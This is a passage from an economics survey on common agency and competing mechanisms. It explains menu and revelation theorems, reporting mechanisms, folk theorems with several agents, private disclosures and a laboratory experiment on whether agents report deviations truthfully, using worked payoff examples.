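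Suppose, for example, that θ is 10 and λ is -0.5, with values in dollars. Seller 1 charges q² dollars for q units, and seller 2 offers a package of 4 units, which the buyer accepts. Another unit from seller 1 is then worth $8 to the buyer, who orders 4. If seller 2 withdraws the package, another unit from seller 1 is worth $10, and the buyer orders 5, although its type has not changed.

If seller 1 used a direct mechanism in which the buyer reported only θ, an honest buyer would get the same quantity in both cases. Seller 1 would lose nothing as long as seller 2 made the expected offer, because seller 1 can allow for that offer in advance. But seller 2 could then change its offer without affecting what seller 1 sells, which may make a change more tempting. With the price schedule, the buyer's order also depends on its market information, meaning what it knows about the other principals' offers.

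### Best replies to fixed offers

When the other principals' offers are fixed, a principal still needs to ask only for the agent's type. Suppose the others offer menus, which are sets of decisions from which the agent picks. For each decision d<sub>i</sub> of principal i and each type t, define

v<sub>i</sub>(d<sub>i</sub>, t) = max u(d<sub>i</sub>, d<sub>-i</sub>, t),

where u is the agent's payoff and the maximum runs over everything in the other menus. Martimort and Stole (2001), in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games*, use a function of this kind to find a principal's best reply as if there were no other principals. It plays the same role as the modified payoff in a separate team. But an agent in a separate team has to average over the rivals' decisions, whereas a shared agent chooses them from the menus.

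As in a separate team, the principal can replace any mechanism with a direct one, in which the agent reports its type and gets the decision that type would have obtained under the original mechanism. Feng (2026), in *Decomposing Common Agency*, proves that a principal can therefore find its best menu by considering only direct mechanisms, if its payoff depends only on its own decision and the agent's type, and if the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour.

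Similar reasoning explains why an equilibrium in direct mechanisms can remain an equilibrium when principals can use richer ones. A principal that deviates to a richer mechanism could have offered each type the same decision through a direct one, and in equilibrium the agent has a response that makes this direct deviation unprofitable. The same response is also optimal in the richer mechanism, so it can deter that deviation too.

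The argument assumes that the other principals do not randomise over their offers and that the richer mechanism uses only decisions that direct mechanisms could use. Peters (2003), in *Negotiation and take it or leave it in common agency*, proves a result of this kind. Equilibria in which principals make single take-it-or-leave-it offers without randomising remain equilibria when menus become available.

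Principals may need a richer mechanism even when a direct one is a best reply to the other principals' current offers, because the richer one may also deter those principals from changing their offers.

### An option that the agent never chooses

Martimort and Stole show this with an example in which the agent has no private information and takes no action of its own. Each principal chooses A, B or C. The cells give the payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent, in that order:

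| | Principal 2 chooses A | Principal 2 chooses B | Principal 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 chooses A | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | -1, 5, 10 |
| Principal 1 chooses B | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Principal 1 chooses C | 5, -1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Since the agent has only one type, a direct mechanism is a single decision. Both principals choosing C is an equilibrium, because neither can get more than 0 by switching. If both choose B, either could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by switching to A, so this is not an equilibrium.

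Now suppose the principals can offer menus and both offer {B, C}. The agent does best by picking B from each, so everyone gets 1. If principal 1 switches to A, the agent gets 2 by picking B from principal 2 and 10 by picking C, so it picks C and principal 1 gets -1. The same happens if principal 1 offers any menu that includes A, and principal 1 cannot get more than 1 with B and C alone. Offering {B, C} is therefore an equilibrium.

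The agent never picks C in this equilibrium, but C has to be on both menus. As long as principal 1 offers {B, C}, principal 2 could offer only B and still get a payoff of 1, so a direct mechanism is among its best replies. But if principal 2 offered only B, principal 1 would switch to A.

The example also works only if the principals cannot offer lotteries. Martimort and Stole make this assumption because a court may find it hard to verify that a principal randomised as promised. Peters (1999), in *Common Agency and the Revelation Principle*, notes that lotteries would upset the equilibrium. Principal 1 could offer A with probability 0.1 and B otherwise. The agent would then expect 1.1 from picking B from principal 2 and 1 from picking C, so it would pick B, and principal 1 would earn 1.1 on average. C no longer deters principal 1, because A is too unlikely to make C attractive to the agent.

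The same payoffs show why direct equilibria in which principals randomise over their offers may not remain equilibria when menus are allowed. If principals can offer only single decisions, there is an equilibrium in which each offers A with probability 1/12, B with probability 5/12 and C with probability 1/2. Each principal's expected payoff is 5/12. With menus, principal 1 can offer {B, C} instead. The agent sees which decision principal 2 has drawn, so it can pick C from principal 1's menu when principal 2 offers A, and B when principal 2 offers B. This doubles principal 1's expected payoff to 5/6. The deviation would not work in a separate team, because the agent would not see what the rival had drawn.

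### Why the simulation argument breaks down

A shared agent's strategy depends on the other principals' offers as well as on its own type, so a principal who knows only the agent's type cannot simulate that strategy.

Martimort and Stole consider the loss of unchosen options the most important consequence. Sellers' price schedules often include prices for quantities that nobody buys in equilibrium, and these prices can affect what a rival seller wants to offer. A direct mechanism that records only what each type buys omits these prices.

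Direct mechanisms can also lose correlation between the principals' decisions. In an example from Peters's 1999 paper, the agent is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2, and both principals offer the menu {A, C}. Type 2 picks A from both, and everyone gets 3. Type 1 gets 3 by picking A from one principal and C from the other. The principal that supplies C then gets 5, and the one that supplies A gets -1. Type 1 tosses a coin to decide which principal supplies C, so each principal expects 2 from type 1 and 2.5 overall. If the principals relied only on honest reports of type, each could toss its own coin, but both would sometimes choose the same option. Martimort and Stole regard this as a minor difficulty, because the agent could report the result of a coin toss along with its type.

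One principal may want the agent to lie to another and may design its offer to make lying worthwhile. An equilibrium with truthful reports may then not exist. Martimort and Stole trace this problem to Myerson's example.

### The menu theorem

The menu theorem is another way to narrow the search. Peters arrived at it independently of Martimort and Stole, who call it the delegation principle. For any equilibrium in which principals offer general mechanisms to a single agent, there is an equilibrium in which they offer menus and every type of the agent gets the same decisions with the same probabilities. If the original mechanisms could use lotteries, the menus may contain them too.

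When the agent takes no hidden action, the proof constructs the new equilibrium as follows:

1. Replace each mechanism with the menu of everything the agent could obtain from it by sending some message.
2. Different mechanisms may lead to the same menu. Let each principal offer a menu with the total probability that it gave to those mechanisms.
3. When the principals offer their equilibrium menus, let the agent pick each combination with the probability it would have had, on average, under the mechanisms behind those menus.
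4. When a principal offers an unexpected menu, choose some mechanism that would have led to this menu, and let the agent pick what it would have obtained under that mechanism.

The agent has the same options as before, so its old choices are still optimal. A principal that deviates to a new menu gets what it would have got by deviating to the corresponding mechanism. That deviation was not profitable in the original equilibrium, so deviating to the menu is not profitable either.

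The menus must respect any limits on the original mechanisms. For example, if the agent could send only two messages to a principal, that principal's menus can contain at most two items. A longer menu might give the principal a profitable deviation that the original mechanisms did not allow.

If the agent also takes a hidden action, the menus become more complicated, because what a principal tells the agent about the principal's decision can affect what the agent does next. In Peters's version of the theorem, each menu item is therefore a joint lottery over decisions and messages to the agent.

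### What the theorem leaves open

An equilibrium in menus also survives when principals gain access to other mechanisms, provided that the agent responds to each new mechanism as it would to a menu with the same options. But the agent may respond differently. In Peters's coin-toss example, principal 1 could deviate to a direct mechanism that chooses C for type 1 and A for type 2. The agent can still get either option through its report. If it keeps tossing a coin when it is type 1, principal 1 gains nothing. If it always reports honestly, principal 1 gets 5 from type 1 and 3 from type 2, or 4 on average, and the original equilibrium fails. The agent is equally well off either way. Peters calls menu equilibria weakly robust because there is always an optimal response that preserves the equilibrium, but not every optimal response does.

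Pavan and Calzolari point out that the theorem does not identify which menus principals will offer or what the agent will choose from them. An analyst of the menu game has to consider sets of decisions or lotteries and specify the agent's choice from every combination of these sets, rather than search F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>) as in a separate team.

There may also be many equilibria. Martimort and Stole (2003), in *Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria*, find a large set of them when principals compete with price schedules and one principal's contract directly affects another's payoff. They attribute the set's size to offers that the agent does not choose. Some later work narrows the set by selecting one equilibrium allocation, called the maximal allocation. Martimort, Semenov and Stole do this for agents that must deal with all the principals or none. Martimort and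 Stole (2024), in *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information*, do it when principals offer payments that depend on the agent's action and the agent may accept any subset of the offers.

### Reporting what the other principals will do

A principal can restore truthful reporting by having the agent describe the other principals' mechanisms as well as report its type. But those mechanisms may in turn require the agent to describe this principal's mechanism, so the descriptions can become endlessly complicated. Pavan and Calzolari avoid this by having the agent report to each principal only its type and the decisions it is obtaining from the others.

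In this kind of mechanism, the agent reports its type t and the other principals' decisions d<sub>-i</sub> to principal i, whose decision is a function φ<sub>i</sub>(t, d<sub>-i</sub>) of these reports. The mechanism is incentive compatible if, for every t and d<sub>-i</sub>, φ<sub>i</sub>(t, d<sub>-i</sub>) is the best decision for an agent of type t among those the mechanism can produce, given d<sub>-i</sub>.

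In the three-decision example, each principal can use the following rule instead of the menu {B, C}:

| Agent's report about the other principal | Principal's decision |
|---|---|
| "A" | C |
| "B" | B |
| "C" | C |

The rule is incentive compatible because the agent prefers C to B if the other principal chooses A, prefers B to C if the other chooses B, and is indifferent if the other chooses C. In equilibrium, the agent reports "B" to both principals and gets B from both. If principal 1 deviates to A, the agent truthfully reports "A" to principal 2, which then chooses C. Principal 2 thus carries out the threat without asking what principal 1 offered or which options the agent declined.

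The buyer's report to each of the two sellers can be even simpler. Seller 1 can ask for the value of another unit, θ + λq<sub>2</sub>, which is $8 if the buyer takes the package and $10 if it does not. Pavan and Calzolari use this simplification when each seller's profit depends only on its own sales and the value of another unit rises with θ in equilibrium. The requirement that the buyer report honestly then restricts quantities and payments as it did in the contest between teams, with the reported value in place of the member's efficiency. Pavan and Calzolari use these restrictions to show that the sellers cannot sustain the quantities that would maximise their joint profit.

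### When these reports lose nothing

Pavan and Calzolari's main result concerns equilibria in which nobody randomises over mechanisms or reports and the agent's strategy is Markovian. A strategy is Markovian if the agent's choice from a given menu depends only on its type and the decisions it obtains from the other principals, not on options it declined elsewhere. Every outcome of such an equilibrium in the menu game is also an outcome of an equilibrium in which the agent truthfully reports to each principal its type and the decisions it obtains from the others. Conversely, every equilibrium outcome of the game with these reporting mechanisms is an equilibrium outcome of the menu game.

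They think most real agents behave this way. A buyer's order from one seller may well depend on how much it buys from another, but it is unlikely to depend on which of the other seller's packages it turned down. However, declined options can matter when the agent is indifferent, as an example of theirs with two types shows. Principal 1 chooses t or b, and principal 2 chooses l or r. Each cell gives the payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent:

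| Decisions | Low type | High type |
|---|---|---|
| t, l | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| t, r | 2, 0, 0 | -2, 0, 2 |
| b, l | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| b, r | 1, 2, 2 | -2, 1, 1 |

Suppose the types are equally likely and both principals offer both of their decisions. The low type picks b and r, the high type picks t and l, and principal 1's expected payoff is 1.5. If principal 1 offered only t, the low type would pick l. The high type would be indifferent between l and r, and could lower principal 1's expected payoff to 0 by picking r.

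With a Markovian strategy, the high type cannot make this threat. It picks l from principal 2 when it gets t from principal 1, so it must also pick l when principal 1 offers only t. Principal 1 would then earn 2 by removing b, so the equilibrium would fail. Carrying out the non-Markovian threat also hurts principal 2, which gets 0 instead of 2 when the high type picks r. The threat works only because the agent is willing to harm both principals when it has nothing to gain.

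Pavan and Calzolari give two conditions under which restricting attention to Markovian strategies loses no outcome of an equilibrium without randomisation:

- The agent always has a single best choice from a principal's menu, given its type and the other principals' decisions.
- The agent has no private information, and whenever several items on a principal's menu are equally good for it, one of them is the worst for all the other principals at once.

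The requirement about the worst item always holds with two principals, since there is only one other principal to punish. It also holds when several retailers buy from one manufacturer and compete on quantity, because selling more to one retailer hurts all the others. The three-decision example therefore meets the second condition.

If the agent has private information, the requirement about the worst item is still sufficient for equilibria that satisfy one more restriction. When a principal makes its equilibrium offer and the agent obtains its usual decisions from the others, the agent must pick its usual decision from that principal too. The high type violates this restriction when it switches from l to r after principal 1 removes b.

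Principals can cover non-Markovian strategies by having the agent also name any principal that has deviated. They can cover randomisation by using mechanisms that respond to a report with a set of decisions the agent likes equally, and let the agent pick one.

At the other extreme, type reports alone can be enough if the agent's ranking of one principal's decisions never depends on the others' decisions. Martimort and Stole describe a retailer that prefers high actions from both wholesalers when demand is strong and low actions from both when demand is weak. Each wholesaler wants the retailer to choose the action that suits demand from its own menu and cannot influence the choice from the other menu. Each therefore offers both extreme actions, and the retailer's report of demand determines which one it gets. Pavan and Calzolari cite a more general result by Andrea Attar and co-authors, which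 applies when the agent takes no action, there are finitely many decisions, and lotteries are ruled out. Type reports then suffice if the agent's preferences are separable in this way and it is never indifferent.

### What truth means for a shared agent

These reports require a broader notion of truth than in separate teams:

| | Separate teams | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Its own principal's mechanism | Every principal's offer |
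| What it reports | Its type, to one principal | Its type and the decisions it is obtaining elsewhere, to each principal |
| What makes a report true | It matches the agent's type | It matches the agent's type and the decisions that its other reports produce |
| What happens if another principal deviates | The agent's report stays the same | A truthful report may change |

An agent in a separate team learns its type before it reports, and nothing it says can change whether a report of that type is true. But whether a shared agent's report to principal 1 is true can depend on what it tells principal 2. In the three-decision example, the agent can truthfully report "B" to both principals, because both then choose B, or "C" to both, because both then choose C. It reports "B" because it gets 1 from doing so and 0 from reporting "C".

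A shared agent sees every principal's offer, so we no longer need an assumption about what it believes about the other offers after an unexpected one. The agent may still be indifferent between several responses, so the equilibrium has to specify which one it chooses.

### Which menus to look for

Feng's method constructs equilibrium menus from ordinary single-principal problems. It works best when each principal's payoff depends only on its own decision and the agent's type. Given the others' menus, each principal uses the function v<sub>i</sub> defined earlier to find its best direct mechanism, then offers a menu of the decisions that this mechanism assigns to at least one type. The analyst still has to find menus that are best replies to one another, but can use standard methods to check each principal's reply.

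These menus may still not form an equilibrium, because each principal's calculation assumes that the agent breaks ties in that principal's favour. In an example of Feng's, principal 1 can offer a or a′, and principal 2 can offer b or b′. When the agent is type 1, principal 1 gets 5 from a and nothing from a′, and principal 2 gets 5 from b and nothing from b′. The agent's two favourite combinations are a with b′ and a′ with b, which it likes equally, so only one principal gets 5, depending on how the agent breaks the tie. When the agent is type 2, it picks a′ and b′, and each principal gets 10.

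Suppose type 1 has probability 0.9. If both principals offer both of their decisions, they share a total of 4.5 from type 1, and each gets 1 from type 2. But principal 1 could guarantee itself 4.5 by offering only a. To prevent this, the agent would have to favour principal 1 in at least 78% of ties, and likewise principal 2. It cannot do both, so offering both decisions is not an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, principal 1 offers only a and principal 2 offers only b.

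Feng's compatibility condition rules out such conflicts. It requires that, for every type, at least one of the agent's best combinations gives every principal the payoff it counted on. This holds automatically in each of the following cases:

- The agent is never indifferent between different combinations of decisions.
- The agent's ranking of each principal's decisions does not depend on the others' decisions.
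- At most one principal offers more than one decision.

If the agent is never indifferent, Feng's method finds exactly the equilibria in which no principal randomises over menus and every item on every menu is chosen by at least one type. It misses equilibria that depend on "strategic shields", Feng's term for items that no type chooses. Option C plays the same role in the three-decision example, although the principals there also care about each other's decisions.

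When principals do care about each other's decisions, the method requires an assumption about how the agent responds to deviations. For an agent that does not randomise, it is enough to assume that its choice never changes when options it would not have picked are removed. Feng notes that this is a substantive restriction, because an indifferent agent could violate it and still be optimising. The high type in Pavan and Calzolari's example violates it by switching from l to r after principal 1 removes b.

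Reports about other principals' decisions can represent menus that include items the agent does not choose. Feng shows this for equilibria in which the agent does not randomise and each menu has no more items than there are possible combinations of the other principals' decisions. But he finds that these reports do not help his method construct new equilibria, because an analyst must already know which unchosen items to include in order to use them.

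In one of Feng's applications, two principals want different things from an agent whose own ideal depends on the sum of the principals' decisions. In some equilibria, one principal offers a short list of broad options, and the other lets the agent choose freely within a range for each option. Feng compares this to a franchiser that allows a few store formats while franchisees adapt prices and products to local conditions.

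### Does an equilibrium exist?

The menu theorem takes an equilibrium as given, so it does not guarantee that one exists. Carmona and Fajardo (2009), in *Existence of equilibrium in common agency games with adverse selection*, prove that every menu game that satisfies certain continuity conditions has a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the agent responds optimally to every combination of menus. Fajardo and Carmona (2006), in *Existence of Equilibrium in The Common Agency Model with Adverse Selection* (slides on an earlier version), allow principals to randomise over menus and assume that payoffs are continuous in the chosen contracts.

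Even with these assumptions, a principal's payoff can jump when a small change in a menu changes the agent's choice. Suppose two suppliers, with costs of $1 and $2, compete to sell one unit to a buyer who values it at $5. If supplier 2 charges $2 and the buyer tosses a coin when prices are equal, supplier 1 has no best price, because it wants to charge just under $2 but can always gain by moving a little closer to $2. If the buyer instead chooses supplier 1 when prices are equal, there is an equilibrium in which both suppliers charge $2.

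Carmona and Fajardo's proof builds on *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules* (Simon and Zame, 1990), which treats the tie-breaking rule as part of the solution to a game instead of fixing it in advance. In a menu game, this means solving for the principals' offers and the agent's tie-breaking rule together. As in the perfect Bayesian equilibrium of Myerson's example, a deviating principal need not get its preferred response.

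## Several agents who can see the rivals' mechanisms

So far, an agent in a separate team has seen only its own principal's mechanism. If mechanisms are public, every agent sees all of them, so a principal can change what agents in other teams report by changing its own mechanism.

In the retail example, suppose manufacturer 2 openly switched to its aggressive contract. If retailer 1 had a low cost, it would notice the switch, claim a high cost and sell 4 cases instead of 6. Team 1's average sales would fall from 5 cases to 4, which would raise the market price by $1 on average. With secret contracts, retailer 1 would not react, so manufacturer 2 would not benefit from the higher price.

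### A deviation that makes the other team's agent lie

Forges and colleagues show that this effect can destroy a principals' equilibrium. In their example, agent 2 is type α or β with equal probability, and one of principal 2's two decisions matches each type. Principal 1 chooses a or b. Agent 1 has nothing to report, and neither agent 1 nor principal 2 cares about the outcome. Each cell gives principal 1's payoff followed by agent 2's:

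| | Team 2's decision matches agent 2's type | It does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 chooses a | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Principal 1 chooses b | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose principal 1 chooses a and principal 2 chooses the decision that matches the reported type. Agent 2 reports truthfully and gets 1, and principal 1 gets 0. With secret mechanisms, this is a principals' equilibrium. If principal 1 switched to b, agent 2 would not see the change and would still report truthfully, so principal 1 would still get 0.

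With public mechanisms, agent 2 sees the switch to b. It now wants a decision that does not match its type, so it lies, and principal 1 gets 1. The public game has another equilibrium, in which principal 1 chooses b and principal 2 gives each reported type the decision that does not match it. Agent 2 is then honest, and principal 1 gets 1. If principal 1 switched to a, agent 2 would lie and principal 1 would get 0.

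### Agents who report on the rival principal

Public mechanisms also let principals use their agents as informants. In another example from Forges and colleagues, two principals play a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Principal 2 cooperates | Principal 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Principal 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each principal has one agent, who has no private information, takes no action and does not care what happens. In a direct mechanism, the agent has nothing to report, so a principal can only commit to a decision or a lottery. Defecting is better whatever the rival does, so both principals defect.

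Now let each principal offer a mechanism that accepts two reports, "same" and "different". The principal cooperates after "same" and defects after "different". Each agent reports "same" if the other principal has offered this mechanism too, and "different" if it has offered anything else. Both principals then cooperate and get 2. A principal that offers another mechanism faces a rival that defects, so it gets at most 1.

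Neither principal can see the other's mechanism when it commits to its own, but each can respond to the other's mechanism through its agent's report. But the equilibrium depends on the agents' indifference. If agent 1 got even slightly more when principal 1 defected, it would always report "different", and principal 1 has no other agent's report to check this against.

### When payoffs depend only on one's own team

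In both examples, one principal's decision directly affects someone in the other team. Attar, Campioni and Piaser (2015), in *On Competing Mechanisms under Exclusive Competition*, conclude that direct mechanisms can be too restrictive even without such effects. In their model, agents choose which principal to join, as bidders choose between auctions, and each agent's payoff depends only on what happens in the team it joins.

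In their example, there are two principals and two agents, and nobody has private information. Agent 1 always prefers to join principal 1, who can favour either agent:

| | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets, if it has also joined |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 favours agent 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Principal 1 favours agent 2 | 5 | 12 |

Principal 2 earns something only if agent 2 joins it alone. It can be generous, in which case agent 2 gets a payoff of 12 and principal 2 gets 8, or stingy, in which case agent 2 gets 8 and principal 2 gets 10. Principal 1 always gets 0.

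Principal 1 asks everyone who joins to send s or s′. It favours agent 1 if it receives exactly one s, and agent 2 otherwise. If both agents join principal 1, agent 1 therefore wants their messages to differ and agent 2 wants them to match. In one equilibrium, principal 2 is generous, agent 1 sends s to principal 1, and agent 2 joins principal 2. If principal 2 became stingy, agent 2 would want to join principal 1 and copy agent 1's message, and agent 1 would want to avoid being copied, so both agents would randomise. Agent 2 would join principal 2 at most half the time, so principal 2 would earn at most 5.

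The article argues that no direct mechanism can support this outcome, because principal 1 would have to favour agent 1 whenever agent 1 joined. Agent 2 could then get only 4 from principal 1, so principal 2 could be stingy without losing agent 2. But the outcome requires principal 1 to favour agent 1 only when agent 1 joins alone. Since the article lets direct mechanisms depend on who joins, principal 1 could favour agent 2 whenever both agents joined. Agent 2 could then get 12 from principal 1, so principal 2 would have to be generous to attract it. The example therefore works only if direct mechanisms cannot depend on who joins.

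A later example, in *Competing Mechanisms and Folk Theorems* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2019), does establish the conclusion. Principal 2 can earn up to 10 if exactly one of two agents joins it, but suffers a large loss if both or neither do. Principal 1 again always gets 0. Let δ be the probability that principal 1 chooses the decision that favours agent 2 when both agents join it. If δ is above 2/5, agent 1 would get less than 8 from joining principal 1 alongside agent 2, and principal 2 can make an offer that agent 1 prefers whatever agent 2 does. If δ is 2/5 or less, agent 2 would get at most 7.7 from joining principal 1 alongside agent 1, and principal 2 can attract agent 2 in the same way. In both cases, the other agent joins principal 1. Principal 2 can therefore earn 10 against any direct mechanism, including those that respond to who joins.

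If agent 1 can send principal 1 just one extra message, principal 2's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 10. Principal 1 uses the message to create a conflict between the agents like the one over s and s′. If principal 2 tries to keep more for itself, the agents either both join it or randomise, in which case sometimes both join and sometimes neither does. The resulting losses make the change unprofitable for principal 2.

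Direct mechanisms can therefore miss equilibria in this setting. But Attar and colleagues prove in their 2015 article that if agents report truthfully and no principal randomises over mechanisms, an equilibrium in direct mechanisms survives when principals can offer more elaborate ones. The reasoning is similar to that for a shared agent, but it requires each agent's payoff to depend only on its own team.

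### A language for describing mechanisms

Agents in these examples needed only a couple of messages, but in general a principal might want to know everything about its rivals' mechanisms. This leads to the same endless descriptions as with a shared agent. For example, a retailer who described only the prices in manufacturer 2's contract would leave out how those prices respond to reports about manufacturer 1.

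Larry Epstein and Michael Peters resolved this problem in 1999 by constructing a language that can describe any mechanism, including mechanisms that use the language. Each message is an infinite sequence of numbers, and mechanisms that accept such messages are called universal. Epstein and Peters prove a revelation principle, which states that any equilibrium outcome principals can reach with some set of mechanisms is also an equilibrium outcome when they offer universal ones. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) note in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* that the result covers equilibria in which each agent joins one principal and nobody randomises.

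The theorem shows that a sufficient language exists, but it is little help in finding equilibria, because an analyst would have to search through mechanisms whose inputs are infinite sequences.

### Majority reports

Takuro Yamashita found a much simpler set of messages in 2010 for settings with at least three agents who can all communicate with every principal. Each agent reports its type and recommends a direct mechanism to each principal. If all the agents, or all but one, recommend the same mechanism, the principal runs it on the reported types. Otherwise, it makes some fixed decision. Attar and colleagues call this a recommendation mechanism.

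Suppose three agents see both mechanisms in the prisoner's dilemma and report to both principals. All three recommend cooperation if both principals have offered recommendation mechanisms. If one principal has offered something else, they all recommend that the other principal defect. No agent can change a principal's decision alone, because two matching recommendations are enough to determine it. Agents will therefore go along with a punishment even if they would rather avoid it, whereas with a single informant, a preference worth one cent was enough to destroy the equilibrium.

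The principals still cannot see one another's mechanisms, but when one of them deviates, the recommendations the others receive now reliably change. This requires at least three agents, because if there were only two and they disagreed, a principal could not tell which one had departed from the expected recommendation.

The threat of punishment supports a very large set of outcomes. By Yamashita's theorem, the set includes every outcome without lotteries that is incentive compatible for the agents and gives each principal at least a minimum payoff. This minimum is what the principal gets when its rivals choose the mechanisms that hurt it most, it chooses its best reply, and the agents then play the equilibrium that is worst for it. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems, after similar results for repeated games.

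In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimum is 1, because a principal whose rival defects does best by defecting too. If principals may use lotteries, let p and q be the probabilities with which principals 1 and 2 cooperate in equilibrium. Their expected payoffs are

1 - p + 2q and 1 - q + 2p.

The agents can punish any deviation by recommending that the other principal defect, so any p and q that give both principals a payoff of at least 1 can be an equilibrium. This includes every pair in which neither probability is more than twice the other. With direct mechanisms alone, the only equilibrium is p = q = 0.

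Michael Peters and Cristián Troncoso-Valverde proved a related theorem in 2013 for settings with at least seven players and no distinction between principals and agents. Each player commits to an encrypted message about its type before seeing the others' mechanisms. This allows harsher punishments, because players cannot adjust their reports once they know whom they are punishing.

### Do people name the deviator truthfully?

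The majority can also lie in equilibrium. If three agents all recommend punishment when nobody has deviated, none of them can change the result alone. Han and Leal (2026), in *Competing mechanisms in games played through agents*, tested in a laboratory whether people report deviations honestly. Their theory covers agents without private information, who only have to say which principal, if any, has deviated. They prove that these simple reports support every equilibrium outcome that more complex messages could.

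Han and Leal (2024), in *Competing Mechanisms in Games Played Through Agents*, an earlier version of the article, describe the experiment in detail. In the main treatment, 140 participants played in groups of two principals and two agents. The groups stayed together for 16 paid rounds after three practice rounds. Each round went as follows:

1. Each principal wrote two payment schedules, A and B, which specified what it would pay each agent for each action.
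2. After seeing the other's schedules, each principal either kept its own or replaced both with a single new schedule.
3. The agents saw all the offers and told each principal whether the other had replaced its schedules.
4. A principal that had kept its schedules used A if both agents said "no" and B if both said "yes". If they disagreed, it paid nothing.
5. The agents chose their actions, which determined what the principals earned.

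If B paid more than A, both agents could gain by falsely reporting a deviation, but if only one of them lied, both would lose their payments from that principal.

The experiment produced 724 pairs of reports that affected payments:

| Reports | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both true | 67.3% |
| One true, one false | 26.1% |
| Both false | 6.6% |

Of the 68 agents whose reports the researchers could analyse, 20 never lied and another 10 lied less than a tenth of the time. The 67.3% includes pairs in which the agents had nothing to gain by lying, so it probably overstates how honest they were when tempted. When both agents had something to gain, the probability that both lied was about 7 percentage points higher on average.

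Agents coordinated better over time on both true and false reports. According to Han and Leal, the average predicted probability that both agents would lie rose from about 9% at the start to just under 20% by the end. The earlier version of their paper calculates these figures for agents who both have an incentive to lie. By the last round, the probability was nearly 40% in many groups but still below 5% in some. Because the groups never changed, the experiment cannot separate learning about a partner from learning about the game.

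On average, agents in groups that never produced a pair of false reports earned about 8% more than agents in groups that did, because groups that tried to lie together often ended up with conflicting reports and no payment.

The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether principals would use such reports to collude. The median difference between schedules A and B was small, so most principals did not threaten a noticeably different response to a deviation. About a third of them abandoned their original schedules. Their offers also became more competitive over time, the opposite of what one would expect in a collusive equilibrium.

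### When agents can talk to only one principal

Yamashita's construction requires every agent to communicate with every principal. In many markets, people communicate only with the firm they deal with. The 2019 article by Attar and colleagues includes a second example that shows how much this matters. Two principals each choose A, B or C, with these payoffs:

| | Principal 2 chooses A | Principal 2 chooses B | Principal 2 chooses C |
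|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 chooses A | 1, 1 | -1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Principal 1 chooses B | 1, -1 | -1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Principal 1 chooses C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each principal can guarantee itself a payoff of 0, and hold the other to 0, by choosing C. The minimum in Yamashita's theorem is therefore 0 for both. If all the agents could talk to both principals, the principals could both choose A in equilibrium, because the agents could respond to a deviation by recommending C.

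But suppose that agent 1 always joins principal 1, agents 2 and 3 always join principal 2, and agents can talk only to the principal they join. If principal 2 switches to B, only agent 1 can tell principal 1. Agent 1 then gets 2 if principal 1 chooses A and -2 otherwise, so agent 1 sends whatever message leads to A, and principal 2 gets 2. Both principals get 0 in every equilibrium, however many messages the agents can send and even if the principals randomise.

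Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2021) say in the published version of *Competing Mechanisms and Folk Theorems* that Myerson's model of separate teams inspired this example. The prisoner's dilemma also had separate teams, but its agents were willing to report a deviation because they were indifferent. In this example, the only agent who can report a deviation would lose by doing so.

The example with the extra message shows that a minimum calculated from direct mechanisms can be too high. Principal 2 can earn 10 against any direct mechanism, so that minimum would be 10, but its equilibrium payoff can be as low as 0. To find a principal's true minimum, an analyst may need to know which messages the agents can send, as well as everyone's decisions and payoffs. The 2021 version adds that this result still holds if agents can talk to principals they have not joined.

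### Telling agents different things

The folk theorems also assume that all agents know the same things about each mechanism. Attar, Campioni and Piaser constructed a game in which none of Yamashita's equilibria survives if a principal can deviate to a mechanism that communicates privately with agents. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* develops this idea for agents who have private information and take no actions. In its model, principals announce mechanisms publicly but can also send each agent a "private disclosure", a private signal about how the mechanism will operate. For example, an auctioneer might tell only some bidders the reserve price.

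In its first example, the state is L or H with equal probability, and each of two principals chooses L or H. Agents 1 and 2 know the state, and agent 3 does not. Principal 2 gets 5 if principal 1's choice matches the state and 6 if it does not. Principal 1 gets the negative of principal 2's payoff, so it wants to match the state but needs the agents to tell it what the state is. All three agents have the same payoff:

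| | Principal 2's choice matches the state | It does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1's choice matches | 8 | 1 |
| Principal 1's choice does not match | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Without private disclosures, the agents can keep principal 2's payoff down to 5. Suppose principal 2 always chooses L. The agents can all recommend that principal 1 choose L if agents 1 and 2 both report L, and H otherwise. In state L, the agents get 8 if both informed agents report honestly and 4.5 if either one lies. In state H, they would prefer principal 1 to choose L, but neither informed agent can cause this alone because one honest report of H is enough for principal 1 to choose H. Principal 1's choice therefore always matches the state.

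Now suppose principal 2 chooses L with probability 0.6 and H otherwise, and tells only agent 1 which it has chosen. When principal 2's choice does not match the state, agent 1 knows it will get 1 if principal 1 is right and 4.5 if principal 1 is wrong. It therefore wants principal 1 to be wrong, as principal 2 does. To hold principal 2 to 5, principal 1 would have to ignore agent 1. Agent 3 does not know the state, so agent 2 alone would have to determine principal 1's choice. But in state H, agent 2 expects only 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8 if principal 1 is right, compared with 4.5 if it is wrong. Agent 2 would therefore lead principal 1 to choose L in both states, and principal 2 would get more than 5.

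With the right probabilities, principal 2 can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 5⅙, whatever mechanism principal 1 offers. If principal 2 told both informed agents its choice, principal 1 could again check each agent's report against the other's, and the agents could limit principal 2's payoff to 5.

### Signals that mean nothing alone

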